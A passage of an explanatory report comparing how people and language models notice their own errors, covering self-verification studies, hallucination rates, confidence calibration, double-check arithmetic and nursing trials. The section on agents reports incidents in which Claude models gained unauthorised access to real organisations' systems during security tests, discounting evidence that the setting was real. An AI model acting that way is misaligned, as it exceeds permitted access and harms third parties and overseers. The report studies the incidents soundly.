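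Repeating the check did not help much either. In a test where the models checked and revised their answers over five rounds, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the collection, were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right.

Asking the model a narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

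These were small models, and the questions were hard for them. Their verdicts were wrong almost half the time, so the effect may be larger or smaller in stronger models.

### What training has changed

A widely cited 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues argued that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning. According to Kumaran and colleagues' summary, the paper found that models asked to reconsider their answers without outside feedback failed to correct their errors and sometimes did worse. Other researchers found improvements with different prompts. The paper's findings now apply mainly to models from before reasoning training became common.

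Reasoning training usually relies on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In some successful attempts, the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, so it can learn to correct its mistakes.

This training seems to have closed most of the gap that Tsui measured. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. The clearest comparison is Qwen3-14B, which can run with reasoning on or off. When an error was planted in its own reply, it averaged 11.7% success with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the average to 86.8%, which suggests that the model already had the ability and that reasoning mode led it to use it.

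Recovering from a planted error is easier than noticing an error one has good reason to believe. A model may also write text that looks like checking without checking anything. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite analyses in which much of the apparent checking in models' reasoning had little effect on the final answer.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model learns to check its work as it gets better at answering. They trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. They rewarded one version for solving problems and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were right. The second version judged equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it could not earn a high reward by approving everything.

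For the smallest model, learning to solve problems did not make it better at checking its own solutions, but learning to check improved both skills. The table shows how often the models correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
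| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to check gave the best result at every size, but its advantage over training to solve almost disappeared in the largest model, and may not exist in models hundreds of times larger. Across six mathematics tests, the models trained only to check solved problems about as accurately as those trained to solve them. The largest of them used roughly a quarter as many tokens, perhaps because it used fewer on unproductive checks.

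In December 2026, Samanta and colleagues still called self-verification the bottleneck. They tested eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, in a loop where each model checked its answer, located the first bad step and resumed from just before it. The checks flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and accepted 74.9% of right ones. By the end, the loop had corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong.

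The loop's value depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If those rates applied to a model that got 60 of 100 questions right, the loop would correct about 4 wrong answers and make about 2 right answers wrong. For a model that got 90 right, it would correct about 1 and make between 3 and 4 wrong. The two effects cancel out at an initial accuracy of about 73%. This is only an illustration, because more accurate models may well change a smaller share of their right answers to wrong ones, but it shows how a check with an apparently good record can do harm when errors are rare.

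The errors that remain in better models may also be harder to notice. Li had three models classify their own errors on school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its errors as miscalculations. DeepSeek-Chat, which got 94% of the problems right, classified about three quarters of its errors as misunderstandings of the problem or faulty logic, and corrected only 5 of 30 when asked to verify its work. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just 30 errors and the model classified them itself. But if training removes miscalculations faster than errors of understanding or logic, models could catch a smaller share of their own errors even as they improve.

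Some errors can be caught without relying on the model to notice them. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) used an ordinary computer program to check a model's mathematical working as the model wrote it. The program calculated both sides of each equation it could interpret. If the two sides differed, it interrupted the model, pointed out the faulty line and let the model try again.

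The accuracy of three open models rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points, with the largest gain from 62.4% to 68.0%. Almost all the improvement came in answers where the program had found a discrepancy. The interruption prompted the model to reconsider, as "Wait" does, but it appeared only after a calculation failed the program's check. The program can catch a wrong sign or a bad expansion, but it can't detect that the model misread the question or chose the wrong method if the equations balance.

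### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model that can tell when it does not know something could say so instead of giving a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often they guess instead. Its test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When the company launched the test, it reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

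The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all the questions it doesn't answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The models did not all run at the same effort setting, which may explain some of the difference.

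A model can have a low rate without self-knowledge, since one that declined every question would score 0%. In one 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. The rate mixes a model's ability to tell what it knows with its readiness to answer, much as a catch rate mixes sensitivity with readiness to object, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy. Scores from different dates also need to be compared with care, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' overall scores.

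Gemma's activations carried more information about its errors than its verdicts did. Similarly, a model that guesses wrong may still have had some internal sign that its answer was doubtful.

### A false premise that agents did not correct

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or using websites. They can follow a plan correctly while being wrong about their situation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during security tests. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September.

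That month, Anthropic analysed all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Claude's instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the setting was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did.

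People made the original error when they set up the tests. The models then made what Reason calls a mistake, because their actions fitted a plan that rested on a false belief. Checking each action against the instructions would not have revealed the problem, because the instructions contained the false belief. A pilot who mishears an altitude also acts on a false belief, but he may have no sign that he misheard, whereas these models had evidence of the problem and gave it too little weight.

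Four incidents cannot show how often agents miss a false premise, because an agent that realised the systems were real and stopped would not have caused an incident. A search for incidents can also miss some. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's AI-run search of 141,000 test transcripts at first missed the fourth incident. The company then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

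## People and models compared on the same tasks

The catch rates reported so far for people and models can't be compared directly. The people studied were nurses, typists and pilots, while the models worked on trivia, mathematics and medical images, and some errors were much easier to see than others. A few researchers have given people and models the same questions, but most measured confidence rather than whether the person or model noticed a particular error. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about self-detection.

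### Five tasks, from football to trivia

The broadest comparison is *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025). People and chatbots predicted the winners of American football games and Oscars, guessed what quick sketches were meant to show, and answered two sets of trivia questions. One set covered public facts that took a lot of work to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The other used a university's unpublished data, such as the average grades of its sports teams. All the models have since been superseded, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

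Participants rated their confidence in each answer and estimated how many they had got right. The estimated total shows whether they were overconfident, while the individual ratings show whether they were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. The last two columns of the table give the probability that a right answer received a higher confidence rating than a wrong one from the same person or run (50% is chance).

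| Task | People tested | Models (runs of each) | People | Models, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 502 | ChatGPT-3.5 (9), Bard (10) | 62% | 61%, 62% |
| Oscars | 106 | ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra (15) | 68% | 79%, 63% |
| Drawing game | 164 | ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash (30) | 83% | 77%, 83% |
| Trivia, public facts | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 (100) | 55% | 60%, 62%, 66%, 57% |
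| Trivia, unpublished data | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 (100) | 57% | 55%, 57%, 53%, 53% |

Cash and colleagues conclude that the models were perhaps slightly better than people at this. The difference depends on how the answers are combined. When the researchers pooled each group's answers, models did better than people in 6 of 14 comparisons and never did worse. When they analysed each person and each run separately, as in the table, models did better in 4, worse in 4 and about the same in 6. Both counts include differences that were only marginally significant. Pooling probably puts people at a disadvantage, because one person's 70% may mean the same as another's 90%, while runs of a single model tend to use the scale similarly.

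The trivia results are weak evidence about people's self-knowledge because people were mostly guessing. They got 11.5 of 22 public-fact questions right and 15.5 of 30 on the unpublished data, when coin tosses would have got 11 and 15. Claude Sonnet got 16.2 of the 22 public-fact questions right, so it had more knowledge on which to base its confidence.

Both people and models were often overconfident. ChatGPT answered 16.3 of the 30 unpublished-data questions correctly but estimated 22.9. On some tasks, though, models estimated their own scores more accurately than people did. On average, Gemini picked 6.1 of 9 Oscar winners and estimated 6.1, while people picked 3.7 and estimated 4.3. On both trivia sets, the two Claude models' estimates were closer to their true scores than people's were to theirs.

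### Estimates before and after the task

In the drawing game and the trivia, participants estimated their total score after a short practice round and again after the main round. They were not told which of their main-round answers were right, so a better second estimate would mean that they had learned something about their errors while making them. This is the closest these studies come to measuring self-detection. The table shows the average distance between the estimated and actual scores before and after the main round.

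| | Drawing game (20 sketches) | Public-fact trivia (22 questions) | Unpublished-data trivia (30 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

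In the drawing game, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10 of the 20 sketches. It identified about one, but afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.

The difference in adjusting expectations was mainly between people and two families of models, ChatGPT and Gemini. People's estimates of their own scores clearly improved in the drawing game, but only marginally on the unpublished-data trivia and not at all on the public facts, where they ended up estimating a score below chance. ChatGPT and Gemini got significantly worse in five of their six comparisons. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a news article from the researchers' university, reported that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations, but Claude Haiku improved both times and Claude Sonnet improved once.

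Oppenheimer's explanation, in the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, is that people remember how hard each question felt and models have no such feeling. Haiku's improvement does not easily fit that explanation. Learning from a task is also different from judging it well, since Sonnet's estimate on the unpublished-data trivia got worse but was still much more accurate than people's improved one.

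Cash and colleagues also checked whether people and models were overconfident about the same items. In the drawing game, people and ChatGPT largely were, with a correlation of 0.91. On the public-fact trivia, people's overconfidence was not significantly related to that of any model. The degree of overlap seems to depend on the task.

### Confidence that barely moves

In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) gave general-knowledge questions about Japan to 87 Japanese-speaking people and 87 runs of GPT-4, with 20 questions in each of three formats. A participant might have to name the country's largest lake, pick it from four options, or answer yes or no when asked if it is Lake Biwa.

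| Format | People: right | People: confidence | GPT-4: right | GPT-4: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 73% | 72% | 87% | 95% |
| Four choices | 73% | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| Open-ended | 52% | 56% | 78% | 93% |

When people had to produce the answer themselves, their confidence fell along with their accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, but its confidence fell by no more than 4. On open-ended questions they got wrong, people's average confidence was 36% and GPT-4's was 85%.

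GPT-4's confidence ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's did in the two-choice format (73% for GPT-4, 70% for people) and the open-ended format (78% and 81%). Neither difference was statistically significant. But GPT-4's ratings clustered near the top of the scale, so a user would have had to learn that a rating of 85% was a sign the answer might be wrong.

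GPT-4 was clearly worse only in the four-choice format. Its figure there was 40%, below chance, because it was slightly more confident when wrong than when right. But it missed only about 12% of the 20 questions, or two or three per run, and probably missed much the same ones each time, so one or two misleading questions could account for the result.

GPT-4 still left fewer errors than people did. It got 22% of the open-ended questions wrong and people got 48% wrong, so people would have had to catch and correct more than half of their errors to match GPT-4's error rate.

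This 2026 comparison is also out of date. The researchers tested people in autumn 2023 and GPT-4 in December 2025, long after newer models had replaced it. They capped GPT-4's replies at 300 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

### What a model's probabilities carry and what it says

Steyvers and Peters report that, across studies, the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it states in words.

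*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares models' stated confidence with their internal probabilities on 2,487 US medical exam questions. All the models tested, including GPT-4, typically gave confidence ratings above 80%, whether their answers were right or wrong. Their internal probabilities were also high, but were significantly more likely to exceed 80% for right answers. When a model was wrong, its probabilities were often spread over several options.

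A model can therefore fail to detect its uncertainty or fail to express it, a distinction that the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* draws from this research. The second failure resembles that of the typists whose fingers slowed after errors they did not report. Training may encourage this failure in models, because people who rate chatbot answers tend to prefer confident ones and models learn from those ratings.

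The gap does not appear on every measure. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence that GPT-4o and two Llama models stated with the probability they assigned to their answers, and found stated confidence slightly better calibrated. They caution that the models had reasoned in writing first, and once a model has written "the answer should be C", the probability of C as the next answer is bound to be high. Their finding about calibration is also compatible with Steyvers and Peters's claim, which is about telling right answers from wrong ones.

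A model's stated confidence also depends on the prompt. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that three models changed their stated confidence when told to answer as an expert or as a layperson, although their accuracy stayed the same. A comparison based on stated confidence therefore partly measures the model's manner of speaking. It is still the relevant comparison for chatbot users, who usually see only the model's words.

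### Comparisons with 2026 models

No published study appears to give a current leading model and a large sample of people the same task and count the errors each notices. Two studies from 2026 do part of this, and both included Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026 that Anthropic has since replaced.

The first is by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable without having been at a particular place, and scored the stated confidence with the Brier score:

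Brier score = average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always gave 25% as their confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and the human scored 0.105. Five of the models scored worse than guessing would.

The only human tested, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% of the questions right, against 76.0% for Opus and 82.7% for Gemini. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as self-knowledge, so the near-tie may hide a human advantage in self-knowledge. The volunteer did beat every model on a separate measure of calibration alone, though one person's results can't represent people in general.

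The second study, *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), tested 69 people, most with a technical background, and eight models. On one task, the correlation between confidence and being right was 0.21 for people and ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for the models. The two groups answered different numbers of questions, the correlations were of different kinds, and human raters hardly agreed on how to score that task. Oliveira says the test is not a valid comparison of people and machines.

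Newer models may well differ from the ones Cash and colleagues tested. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* describes research in which GPT-5 could report on its own decision processes about as well as people can, while GPT-4o could not. This skill is different from noticing an error, but the improvement is a reason not to assume the older results still hold.

### Confidence as a stand-in for noticing

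Low confidence differs from a detected error, and some of the rating scales had no way to record a detected error. In the football and trivia tasks, Cash and colleagues' scale ran from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. A participant who realised a second later that they had picked the wrong team could not report the mistake. The drawing game's scale started at zero, so participants could report that kind of mistake.

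*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained models to predict their own accuracy. On questions unlike those in training, the models' confidence tracked how consistently they gave the same answer more closely than whether the answer was right. The paper cites a similar finding about human perception. If confidence follows consistency, a person or model that makes the same error every time would be confident in it.

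A model's confidence may reflect little that is specific to that model. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested 20 models and found that Claude's self-assessments described Gemini's performance as well as Claude's own. The models seemed to be judging how hard a question is for language models generally. Steyvers and Peters cite earlier research in which models predicted their own behaviour better than another model's, so the question is unsettled.

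In Sellen's diaries, people discovered the largest share of their everyday errors from the outcome. Quizzes also remove that cue, because a trivia question has no outcome until someone reveals the answer, whereas a nurse may see a patient react and a coding agent can run its program. Removing the cue could hurt people more than models or the reverse, and these studies cannot show which.

Cash and colleagues recruited people online, not trained operators, and paid them a cent or two per correct answer, plus small bonuses for accurate estimates. The researchers acknowledge that they compared average people with the best models, and suggest that experts might be a fairer match. They also note that repeated runs of one model are not independent in the way that different people are. A hundred runs of Claude Sonnet are good evidence of how that model performs on those 22 questions, but much weaker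 evidence about models in general.

### What a fair test would hold constant

A fair test would start by giving the person and the model the same task and information. If the person may search the web, the model should be allowed to as well.

A fair comparison would also match the error rates of people and models, because a task's difficulty affects how well either seems to judge its own accuracy. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess would fall within a given number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34%, but the true figure was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they gave an average of 81%, and the true figure was 92%. The models were thus overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one. People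 show the same pattern, so whichever group finds a task harder will tend to look more overconfident.

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had three models judge whether the word "the" had been deleted from a sentence. GPT-5's d′ on the task was more than twice that of either other model. But when the researchers divided meta-d′ by d′ to account for task performance, the differences were too small to settle which model was best at telling its own right answers from its wrong ones.

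A question that is hard for people may be easy for a model, so giving both the same questions can make it difficult to match their error rates. In the age-at-death task, a researcher could get round this by widening or narrowing the permitted range for each participant until everyone was wrong on, say, one answer in five. *GRACE* (2025) uses a quiz format that varies difficulty in another way. People and models get the same series of clues, each easier than the last, and decide when they are sure enough to answer. Participants who answer too early and get it wrong have misjudged their own knowledge, and this shows in their behaviour as well as in a rating.

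Comparisons also need to match the time that people and models get. In the drawing game, people had 15 seconds per sketch, while the models had no equivalent limit. A reasoning model can go over its answer many times in the minute a person takes to do so once. Researchers could set a fixed time for both, or give each as long as the real job allows.

People and models should also get the same feedback. Ideally, each would do the task twice, once with no sign of the outcome and once with the signs that real work provides, such as an instrument reading or a failed program.

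After each answer, the researcher would directly ask the person or model whether the answer was wrong, and count the errors caught and the false alarms. The human group would include people trained for the task. Someone deciding whether to give a job to a person or a model would also need a comparison in which the error rates are not matched, because a hospital, for example, needs to know how many wrong doses remain.

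## How much a second checker adds: the arithmetic and the hospital trials

A second checker can add only the errors that the first one missed. Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of errors, and one checker's miss makes the other's no more likely. The share that gets past both is then:

m × m = m²

Two people who each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%.

A similar multiplication gives the error rate that remains after one person does the work and another checks it. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, uses it to argue for second checks in hospitals. Its *Independent Double Checks* gives the example of a check that catches 95% of errors, which reduces an error rate of 10% to 0.5%.

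Both calculations assume that the second person does as well on the errors the first person made or missed as on any others. This is rarely true of people who share training, surroundings and information.

### Five levels of dependence

If two people have equal error rates and their errors are independent, the chance that both err is the single rate squared. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, called this case "most unusual". Safety analysts seldom have data on how often one person misses what another has missed, so the handbook gives them five levels of dependence to choose from. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) reproduces the formulas below, which are applied here to two checkers who each miss a share m of errors.

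| Dependence | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | Both miss, if m is 1% | Both miss, if m is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | m | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19m) ÷ 20 | 0.06% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6m) ÷ 7 | 0.15% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + m) ÷ 2 | 0.51% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.0% | 10% |

If the first checker misses an error, the second checker's chance of missing it too is m under independence. Low dependence raises that chance by one twentieth of the gap between m and 100%, moderate dependence by a seventh, and high dependence by half. Dependence increases joint misses by a larger factor when the checkers are better. If each checker misses 10% of errors, low dependence makes joint misses about one and a half times as common as they would be under independence. If each misses 1%, joint misses become about six times as common.

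Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. A firm that prepares the return from a customer's records cannot detect a believable but wrong figure in them, so its work depends completely on the customer's. If a man adds up a column of figures twice in the same direction, the dependence between the two attempts is high. If he adds upwards the second time, it is low, although he may still misread the same badly written 3 as an 8. If he starts afresh the next day, his arithmetic is practically independent, but he will probably misinterpret an ambiguous instruction the same way again.

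The handbook advises assuming more dependence between two people when they have similar training, status and responsibility, and when their tasks are close together in time and place. Two nurses from the same ward who check a syringe at the same bedside fit that description well.

The fractions are expert judgements. Swain and Guttmann chose them to give believable answers for nuclear plants, and they tell analysts to use real data wherever it exists. Herberger and Boring also proved that, unless dependence is zero, the formulas obey the laws of probability only when both people have the same error rate.

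Suppose one checker misses 20% of errors and the other misses 40%, with high dependence between them. The formula gives a joint miss rate of 14% if the better checker goes first and 24% if the worse one does. The second figure is impossible because the share of errors that both miss can't exceed the 20% that the better checker misses.

### Errors that are hard for everyone

Two checkers who have never met can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and each checker misses 10% of them. The other half are hard, and each checker misses 50%. Each checker then misses 30% overall. Squaring that rate gives 9% as the share that both miss, but the actual share is 13%, because both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones. The errors that get past the first checker are mostly hard ones, and the second checker finds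 them hard too.

Eckhardt and Lee developed the general formula for software in the 1980s:

share that both miss = m² + variance of the difficulty

The difficulty of an error is the chance that a randomly chosen checker will miss it, and m is the average difficulty. In the example, both difficulties are 0.2 away from the average of 0.3, so the variance is 0.04 and the chance that both checkers miss an error is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. The variance is zero only if every error is equally hard. At the other extreme, every checker spots the same 70% of the errors and misses the other 30%. A second checker would then add nothing, even without knowing the first checker's result.

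A well-known software experiment tested whether people who work separately make errors independently. Engineers had proposed protecting critical systems by having several people write the same program separately and using the output that most of the programs agreed on. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, without discussing the project with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more.

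Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many as would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

The published counts also show how much a second program would have helped. On average, a program failed on 702 of the million tests. Two programs chosen at random both failed on about 13, which is about 36 times as many as independence predicts. The second program was still right on about 98% of the tests the first one failed, which is a large benefit. The 2% that both failed is lower than the 5% or so that even Swain and Guttmann's low level of dependence would give.

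About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the shared faults tended to be subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

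Difficulty may be only part of the explanation. Knight and Leveson also suggest that ordinary testing removes one-off blunders and leaves the misconceptions that many people share. They tested one fairly short program and warn that other programs may behave differently. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

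Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment could justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently. N-version programming has lately attracted new interest because language models can write many versions cheaply, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), although those versions may share faults too.

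### Who has to object

A pair of checkers also needs a rule for disagreements. If one objection is enough to stop an answer, an error gets through only when both checkers miss it, but if both must object, an error gets through when either misses it. The table applies these rules to two independent checkers who, like the one in the earlier example, each catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of right answers.

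| | Errors caught | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 60% | 5% |
| Two checkers, either may object | 84% | 9.8% |
| Two checkers, both must object | 36% | 0.3% |

When two checkers tend to make the same mistakes, both rules give results closer to those of a single checker. A rule that two people must approve an action, such as a large payment, lets either of them stop it by refusing.

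If an objection from either checker is enough to flag an answer, false alarms almost double, which is a serious drawback when errors are rare. Among 1,000 answers with 10 errors, a second checker would catch between two and three more errors and raise about 47 more false alarms. Requiring both checkers to object makes sense mainly where a false alarm does more harm than a missed error.

In hospitals, either nurse in a double check is supposed to be able to stop a dose, but this may not happen in practice. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* describes a simulation in which a more experienced nurse sometimes talked a less experienced colleague out of acting on a suspected error. If both nurses always had to agree before stopping a dose, the pair would catch fewer errors than one nurse working alone.

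### A trial with 82 nurses

Westbrook (2026) argues in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks. Her evidence includes a randomised trial she and her colleagues published in March 2026, which lets us compare the arithmetic with real pairs of checkers.

The trial ran 41 two-hour simulations, each with two nurses from children's hospitals. The nurses gave sets of medicines in which the researchers had planted errors. They checked some sets alone and others as an independent pair. The researchers randomised the order of the two methods and the sets of medicines. The nurses had 640 opportunities to detect an error.

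| | One nurse caught | Two nurses caught | Prediction for two independent nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

One nurse missed 33.7% of the errors. If two nurses' misses were independent, both would miss 11.4% of the errors (33.7% squared), and the pair would catch 88.6%. The second nurse actually added 11.4 percentage points, about half of what independence predicts. The shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if a single nurse caught only 60.9%, the bottom of the margin of error, two independent nurses would catch 84.7%, which is still above 81.9%, the top of the margin for the real pairs.

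Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence predicts 77.5%, almost exactly the observed figure. This is weak support for the formula, because the predictions for the five levels of dependence range from 66.3% to 88.6% and nobody chose the level before seeing the data.

The second nurse may also add less than the raw percentages suggest. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that pairs caught 11% more errors than single nurses in relative terms (margin of error 1% to 21%), compared with 17% before adjustment. Checking in pairs took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

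The benefit was limited to the more experienced nurses. Their pairs caught 82.5% of errors, and the margin of error (77.0% to 86.8%) just includes the rate expected if the two nurses' misses were fully independent. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, pairs caught slightly fewer errors than single nurses, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Shared blind spots or less effort

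At least two explanations fit the overall result. One is that nurses try just as hard in pairs as they do alone but share blind spots. If no nurse could see 20% of the planted errors, and each independently missed 17% of the rest, one nurse would catch about 66% of the errors and two would catch about 78%.

In the second explanation, the nurses have no shared blind spots but pay less attention when they know that someone else is checking. Psychologists call this reduced effort on a shared task social loafing. If each nurse's catch rate fell from 66% to 53%, two independent nurses would again catch about 78%. The pair's total is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the two call for different remedies. A different kind of checker, such as a barcode scanner, might help with shared blind spots, while making one person clearly responsible might work better against loafing.

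The researchers therefore measured loafing separately, by comparing how many errors nurses caught alone with how many they caught as the first checker in a pair. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect the planted errors when working in pairs. This must refer to individual nurses, since the pairs caught more errors in total.

A 10% fall would lower each nurse's catch rate from 66.3% to about 60%, and two independent nurses at that level would catch about 84% of errors. That much loafing would explain a little under half of the shortfall. Shared blind spots could account for the rest, or the second nurse may have loafed more than the first. Some nurses may also have noticed an error and let a colleague reassure them.

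Loafing was strongest among the less experienced nurses, who caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as first checkers. Given the figures in the table, they would have caught about 58% of errors as first checkers. Two independent nurses who each caught 58% would together catch about 82%, but the real pairs caught only 67%, so loafing alone can't explain the result. Shared blind spots alone can't either, because they could not bring a pair below the 73% that one nurse caught. If the result for this group is more than chance, the explanation is probably loafing combined with shared blind spots, or nurses who dropped correct objections.

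Westbrook points out that the less experienced nurses did better than their senior colleagues when they checked alone. They may take more care when they carry the whole responsibility and rely more on the other person when they share it, but the trial measured how many errors they caught, not what they were thinking.

Other experiments have measured effort directly. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes studies in which people could verify the decisions of an automated system in a chemical plant. They verified fewer decisions when working in a team of two than when working alone. In one of these studies, teams did not verify significantly more decisions than people working alone, even counting every decision that at least one member verified. The drop in individual effort is clearer evidence of loafing than a drop in catch rate, which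 could have other causes.

### A smaller trial with the opposite pattern

In an earlier simulation, second checkers added more than they would have if the two checkers missed errors independently. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checks while they treated a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers planted two errors, a wrong dose for the patient's weight and a wrong vial.

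| Planted error | Single check | Double check | Prediction for two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 17% |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 79% |

The wrong-dose figures are based on 2 of 22 pairs catching the error in the single-check group and 7 of 21 in the double-check group. If two more single-check pairs had caught it, the prediction for two independent checks would have been 33%, the same as the rate observed in the double-check group. The trial is reasonable evidence that a second check helps, but it is too small to show that double-checking does better than two independent checks would.

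The trial also shows how much the value of a second check depends on the type of error. Every double-checking pair caught the wrong vial, which a nurse can see by reading the label, but two thirds missed the wrong dose, which takes a calculation to discover.

### Checks on real wards

Nurses in a simulation follow the checking method the researchers set, but on real wards they usually don't check independently, even when the rules require it. In 2016, Westbrook and her colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses and explained in detail how to do one. Nurses independently checked 36 of those 3,563 doses (1%) and did a primed check for 92.5%. The remaining 6.5% received an incomplete check or none.

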